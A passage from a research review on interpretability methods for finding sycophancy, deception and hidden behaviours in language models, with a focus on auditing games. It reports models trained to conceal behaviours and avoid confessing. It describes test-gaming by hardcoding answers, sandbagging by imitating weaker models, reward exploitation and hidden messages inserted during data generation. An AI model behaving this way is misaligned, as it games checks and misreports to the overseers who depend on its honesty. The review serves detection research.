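At 70 billion parameters, ablating the shared heads no longer had a clear effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B still raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, an update of the same model, yet the overlap between the two lists changed only from 57 to 51 of 72 heads. Pandey interprets this as training masking a circuit without removing it. But if the heads detect errors, a less sycophantic model needs them just as much, so there is no reason to expect training to remove them.

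### Deception features in Qwen3-4B

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a random string and a system instruction to keep it hidden, then had a user ask for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. Withholding the string is closer to obeying an instruction to keep a secret than to the deception most people worry about, in which a model deceives someone for its own ends.

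The units were transcoder features, which the researchers picked by hand. They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", followed the attribution links from feature to feature towards the output, and kept features related to secrecy or concealment if steering them could flip the answer. This gave 112 features. They then steered the ten that appeared in the most prompts:

| Steering of the ten features | Answers that had hidden the string | Answers that had revealed it |
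|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | All now reveal it | No unintended change |
| Strengthened | 50% now reveal it | 21% now hide it |

Suppression worked every time, but the researchers subtracted five times each feature's activation, which leaves it at minus four times its original value, far outside its normal range. Confusingly, strengthening the features made the model reveal the secret in half of the cases where it had kept it. The 21% is also hard to interpret, because a garbled answer without the string would count as deceptive.

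The controls were 100 groups of ten drawn from the other 102 features on the same list, so the comparison shows that the most common deception features have stronger effects than the rest, but not how either would compare with random features. Lim and colleagues also built a graph of the links among the ten features. Two of them, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", provided most of the connections. Suppressing only these two made the model reveal the string in every case, compared with 45.8% on average for other pairs from the ten. The graph was useful for choosing which features to test together, but it only connected features the researchers had already selected.

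### Induced sycophancy and verbosity in Qwen-3

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, tried to create misbehaviour. The researchers trained three versions of a Qwen-3 model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One version learned from ordinary preferences, one from pairs that favoured long answers and one from pairs that favoured flattery. They then compared the versions' activations in all 36 layers.

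The training appears not to have changed the models' behaviour. The sycophancy scores were 0.408 for the ordinary model and 0.407 for the one trained to flatter, and the model trained to be verbose wrote answers only about 1% longer. The researchers conclude that the models had learned bad objectives and were hiding them, but a simpler explanation is that the training failed or the measurements were too crude to detect its effect.

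Probes at layer 6 could tell the three models apart almost perfectly. This shows that fine-tuning changed each model differently, which would be true of almost any three fine-tuned models, but it doesn't link those differences to sycophancy or verbosity. When the researchers removed the "sycophancy direction" at that layer, the model produced loops of punctuation. This is unsurprising, because the direction accounted for 87% of the variation in the layer's activations. The automatic sycophancy score rose from 0.42 to 0.63, which the researchers attribute to the scorer failing on gibberish.

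According to the study's abstract, sycophancy and verbosity occupy separate regions "rather than a shared deception circuit", but its conclusion suggests that they share computational primitives. The measurements fit both accounts, since the directions for the two behaviours are 85 degrees apart at layer 6 and only 17 degrees apart at layer 35. But the models showed no measurable misbehaviour, so we can't learn much from either angle about how misbehaviour works.

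### One mechanism or several?

The more reliable cases also give conflicting evidence on whether different kinds of misbehaviour have a common source. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) present the broadest evidence for one in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They used labelled harmful answers to score every weight in a model by how much it supports those answers, left out weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. They zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model.

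Removing weights chosen using a single kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weight sets for different harms overlapped substantially and shared almost nothing with the weights for answering trivia questions. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment by removing weights before fine-tuning. In most cases, removing weights found using bad training data from one field also reduced the misalignment caused by bad data from another. They caution that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful behaviour, because a model with only these weights would not work.

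Dupre la Tour and Mossing's two case studies also suggest that different undesired behaviours can share a feature. In both, strengthening a "provocative" feature had a larger effect than strengthening any other feature they tested. It increased broad misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation of users' beliefs by 40%. This is surprising, since one behaviour is hostile and the other is agreeable.

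*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that steering can change one kind of sycophancy with little effect on others. It used labelled examples to compute one direction for agreeing with false claims, one for agreeing with true claims and one for flattering the user. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the first direction changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point on average. The directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but were nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). The flattery direction was separate from both at every layer.

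Wang and colleagues found evidence for both views. The toxic persona feature became more active in all of their misaligned models, whatever the training data. But strengthening it made the model recommend illegal acts without increasing falsehoods, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase them. No single feature reproduced the full mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

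Steering alone can't show whether two behaviours share a mechanism, because one direction can influence both even if their mechanisms are separate. If agreement and flattery have directions at right angles, a direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so moving along it will increase both. This could explain why many earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one thing, and the provocative feature might work in the same way.

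Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each study counts as a unit:

| Study | Units | What the behaviours share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Weights | Many of the weights for different harms | Harmful answers and trivia use different weights |
| Pandey | Attention heads | Heads for resisting false claims, judging statements and, in part, lying on instruction | Agreement on matters of opinion has its own direction |
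| *Gotta Catch them all* | Heads and directions | Most heads and the strongest direction | Weaker directions, and some heads for agreeing out of warmth |
| *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* | Directions | A general agreement direction in early layers | Three directions in later layers |

None of the four studies found these units by clustering. They found sharing mostly in heads and weights, and separation mostly in directions. Pandey's opinion test shows how the two can occur together. When a user asks about a contested matter with no right answer, many of the heads that respond to false claims also respond, but they write to the residual stream in an almost perpendicular direction (cosine below 0.14).

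*Gotta Catch them all* found a similar split, although its abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry". Of the 96 heads it tested, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for seeking approval or avoiding conflict, and none was specific to either of those two. Ablating the most important specialised heads together had less than 5% of the effect of removing the whole layer.

I think different misbehaviours most likely share a core and each have smaller parts of their own, much like the neurons that Shafran and colleagues found for the days of the week. The core may include general abilities that aren't misbehaviour, such as detecting that a claim is false.

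### What each answer means for clustering

If several kinds of misbehaviour share a mechanism, a module search needs less data. A researcher could pool graded examples of flattery, harmful advice and deception, and look for modules linked to all of them. A module found through a known behaviour could then lead to an unknown one. However, the model may need the shared mechanism. For example, searches on sycophancy and on lying would both find Pandey's heads, and ablating them makes the model worse.

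If one label covers several mechanisms, a single score for the label will hide them. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers 30% of the time, and three unrelated modules each cause a third of them. Removing one module lowers the rate only to 20%. Detecting that drop reliably takes about 290 answers with the module and 290 without it, whereas a drop from 30% to zero would take fewer than 30 of each, so with a smaller sample the module could easily look unimportant. It helps to grade the kinds of sycophancy separately, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* does with agreement and flattery, and to use enough clusters for the modules to separate.

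A shared core with separate parts is the hardest structure to find by clustering. As with the days of the week, finding it requires a method that lets units belong to several groups, such as matrix factorisation.

The choice of what to record in the table also affects which mechanisms clustering can separate. Suppose a head writes the vector $(3, 0)$ when a user makes a false claim and $(0, 3)$ when a user voices an opinion. If the table records only the size of the head's output, both rows contain a 3, and no clustering method could separate the two uses. Recording the output along several directions, or using autoencoder features as the units, would distinguish them. Most of the evidence for distinct mechanisms comes from directions, so a search that clusters whole heads would probably miss the distinctions that matter most for targeted repairs.

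## Does unlabelled search find what a targeted search misses?

Researchers have often compared targeted and unlabelled methods on known concepts, where the targeted methods take little compute and usually work better. Researchers have much less often tested whether an unlabelled search can find behaviour that nobody has described.

### Tests on known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on lists of 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The data for one concept cost less than a cent.

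The detection score is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't (random guessing gives 0.5). For steering, a language model graded whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
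| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The autoencoders lost to difference-in-means on both tasks, even though the concepts came from their own published labels, which should have favoured them. The last two rows show that choosing a feature with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection. Much of the weakness therefore lay in the automatic labels. If the same is true of modules, a researcher could group units without labels, then use labelled examples to choose among the groups, and lose little. Choosing by machine-written descriptions would be riskier. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored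 0.914.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) narrows the steering gap by matching autoencoder features to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. On several of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, steering with the matched features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though it still trailed prompting. The comparison is loose, because the LoRA score comes from different concepts and layers. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with the published labels, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts. The method chooses its features with labelled data, so it is not an unlabelled search.

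*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features improve probes, including when labelled data are scarce or poor. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had made the front page. For each task, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of five standard kinds of probe, then picked again with autoencoder probes added. They picked an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, an autoencoder probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

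The result for deception is similar. In Gemma 2 27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes on autoencoder features mostly matched probes on raw activations or did slightly worse. The main exception was a "harm-pressure" setting, where the features seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

All of these tests specify the concept in advance, so they don't settle Peng and colleagues' claim that autoencoders are strong at discovering unknown concepts. Arora and colleagues say that for many interesting behaviours, researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build the paired examples that targeted methods often use.

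Even knowing the general name of a behaviour may not be enough for a targeted search. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to specific types of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound because they matched the probes after seeing the results, though their experiments on artificial data suggest that it is reachable when the type is known in advance. A developer who knows only that a model might deceive people would therefore get less than a third of the possible gain. An unlabelled search could help if it revealed which types of deception a model has.

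### Audits with a hidden behaviour

An auditing game tests discovery more directly. Researchers train a model to have a behaviour that it conceals, then measure how much a tool improves an investigator's chance of finding it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of such models described here. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

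Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions give 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

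| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
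| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools don't look inside the model. The five that do, which include sparse autoencoders, helped on only one group, the models that had learned from documents and then imitated evasive answers. They raised that group's average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained by the stricter method to avoid confessing, they lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four groups.

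The autoencoder clearly helped in one case, though. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw active features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight of 16. This is close to what supporters of unlabelled search have in mind, since nobody told the agent to look for politics. But the researchers picked this case to illustrate a success, and two of the tools that don't use the model's internals each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

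The agents also overlooked relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant to this behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A catalogue of modules would probably have the same problem on a larger scale, because an investigator with thousands of labelled groups would still have to guess which one points to a fault.

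Earlier audits used human investigators. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams in one exercise discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that concealed their abilities by imitating weaker models, and another team had to work out which models were sandbagging. The investigators classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models. Probes on the activations looked promising, but the investigators struggled to interpret and validate them and so did not trust the results.

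The most striking improvement has come from comparing a model with its original version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gave a GPT-5 agent information from the average change in activations on unrelated text. The agent was more than twice as successful at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details. One model had come to favour cats after fine-tuning on number sequences alone. The words most associated with its change in activations included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent concluded that the training had caused this preference.

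It is unclear how far these results apply to behaviour that arises by accident, because narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

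### Did any audit group the units?

None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench sorts units into modules. The autoencoder tool comes closest. It lists the 50 strongest features at each token, has a language model judge whether they share a theme, and discards the tokens where they don't. The remaining lists resemble small modules, but the tool doesn't check whether the same features are strong together at other tokens.

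*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used groups of neurons to audit a model's ethical reasoning. A clustering tool returned an average of 575 clusters per prompt, each with a title and a neuron count. The tool's export didn't identify the neurons, so the researchers couldn't tell whether clusters overlapped, and the list alone wasn't enough to ablate a cluster. The audit also had no planted behaviour, so there was no known answer to check the clusters against.

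*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) samples many continuations from a model and groups them by both their meaning and the internal features that contributed to them. This can separate answers that look alike but come from different mechanisms. A researcher can then test each group by steering.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) groups training data using a table whose rows are a random sample of real user prompts and whose columns are training examples. Each cell holds the cosine similarity between the change in the model's behaviour on that prompt and a vector for that training example. Hierarchical clustering of the table revealed groups linked to changes in formatting, longer answers and contaminated training examples, none of which the researchers had specified. This is good evidence that clustering can expose a fault nobody named, but the method locates the fault in the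 training data, not in the network's units.

Other tools work with single features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trains one dictionary of features on several models that researchers have already studied. To audit a new model, a researcher fits a linear map that expresses its activations in the same features, then looks for features that the known models lack. This could reveal an unexpected change without anyone describing it in advance.

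*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* presents a method that finds features by grouping prompts by their autoencoder features. In its main test, a user asks for features related to a particular language. The user doesn't need to know which features those are but still has to name the category, so the search is not fully open-ended.

### The frequency problem

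A search without labels can group units only if they act together often enough to be counted. Shilov and colleagues link two neurons only if both are among the top five in their layers on at least five of ten million prompts. The rarer a behaviour is, the more reliably its neurons have to appear:

| The behaviour appears once in | Relevant prompts in ten million | Share on which both neurons must appear |
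|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 prompts | 100 | 5% |
| 1 million prompts | 10 | 50% |
| 10 million prompts | 1 | Cannot qualify |

Suppose a behaviour appears once in a million prompts, and its two neurons each rank in the top five on 70% of those prompts, independently of each other. Both rank in the top five on 49% of them, so the pair has about a 60% chance of appearing together at least five times in ten such prompts. If each neuron ranks in the top five only half the time, the chance drops to 8%.

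The links must also have a z-score of at least 8, which is often stricter than the minimum of five shared prompts. Each layer has 14,336 neurons and five places per prompt, so the average neuron is in the top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts. Two average neurons would appear together on about 1.2 prompts by chance, and a z-score of 8 requires about 8.8 more, so they would have to appear together on roughly nine of the ten relevant prompts. The minimum of five is stricter only if both neurons appear on fewer than about 1,800 prompts. This is probably true of many neurons, because some appear far more often than others.

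A group may form and still go unnoticed, because the researchers had a language model describe only groups that explained at least ten held-out prompts. Among ten million held-out prompts, a once-in-a-million behaviour would appear in about ten, so its group would have to pass all the causal tests on practically every one of them to get a description.

Rare behaviours matter because popular models answer so many prompts. If a service handles 100 million prompts a day, a fault that occurs once in a million prompts will occur about 100 times a day.

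Using autoencoder features instead of neurons may not help. Autoencoders learn by reducing their average reconstruction error, which favours representing frequent topics. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect this is one reason their method worked better when they considered only common tags.

### Ways to catch rare behaviour

Lowering the thresholds would let in too much noise. The 30 layers in the Llama search contain about 92 billion pairs of neurons. If all neurons appeared equally often and independently, around 750 million pairs would appear together at least five times by chance. The z-score threshold removes nearly all of them, along with some real pairs.

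A search over more text is less likely to miss a rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million prompts would appear about 100 times in a billion, but the attribution step would take 100 times as much compute as it would for ten million. More text of the same kind also can't reveal behaviour that never occurs in it.

The cheapest remedy is to enrich the corpus with prompts likely to produce the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues drew their extra prompts, about 470,000 after filtering, from five kinds of material:

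| Added material | Prompts kept |
|---|---|
| Computer code in 16 languages | 246,000 |
| Articles, prepositions and pronouns in French, German, Spanish and Russian | 99,000 |
| Quiz questions | 50,000 |
| Famous texts the model has memorised | 46,000 |
| Points where a text switches language | 29,000 |

If a behaviour occurs once in ten million prompts, adding 1,000 prompts that show it would raise the number of relevant prompts from one to about 1,000. The behaviour's neurons would then need to appear together on only 0.5% of those prompts to reach the minimum count. The extra computing would be negligible.

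The drawback is that the investigator must again guess what to look for. An investigator with 1,000 prompts that produce a behaviour has about seven times as many examples as AxBench used per concept, and could compute a difference-in-means direction in minutes. An unlabelled search might still show which neurons are involved and whether they form one group or several, but it would no longer discover the behaviour itself.

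A reasonable compromise is to guess which situations are likely to produce faults, without describing the faults themselves. A developer could add conversations in which users ask for medical advice, state political opinions, make mistakes or give the model access to their files. In AuditBench, for example, one hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that look inside the model helped to find it. The autoencoder tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't suggest that the user was an Anthropic researcher. A corpus with many kinds of users asking for feedback would have been more likely to reveal the behaviour.

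Other methods don't require the behaviour to appear first. The activation differences that revealed the love of cats, for example, came from unrelated web text. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes some of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours even when the researchers didn't know the trigger and the training examples didn't closely resemble the behaviour. The researchers say they still need to compare it with other auditing methods. If it works more widely, it could make a rare behaviour common enough for a module search to find. But the fine-tuning might also change the modules, so researchers would have to check any module found this way in the original model.

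AuditBench would be a good test of module discovery, and its models have been released, including smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Someone could build modules from a corpus chosen without knowledge of the 14 behaviours, give the catalogue to the same agent, and see whether it beats the 35.5% achieved with chat alone. The results should be separated by how often each behaviour occurs in ordinary use. One model flatters users in most conversations, while another inserts hidden messages about AI welfare only when it believes it is generating synthetic training data. A module search that found only the flattery would add little to what ordinary conversation reveals.
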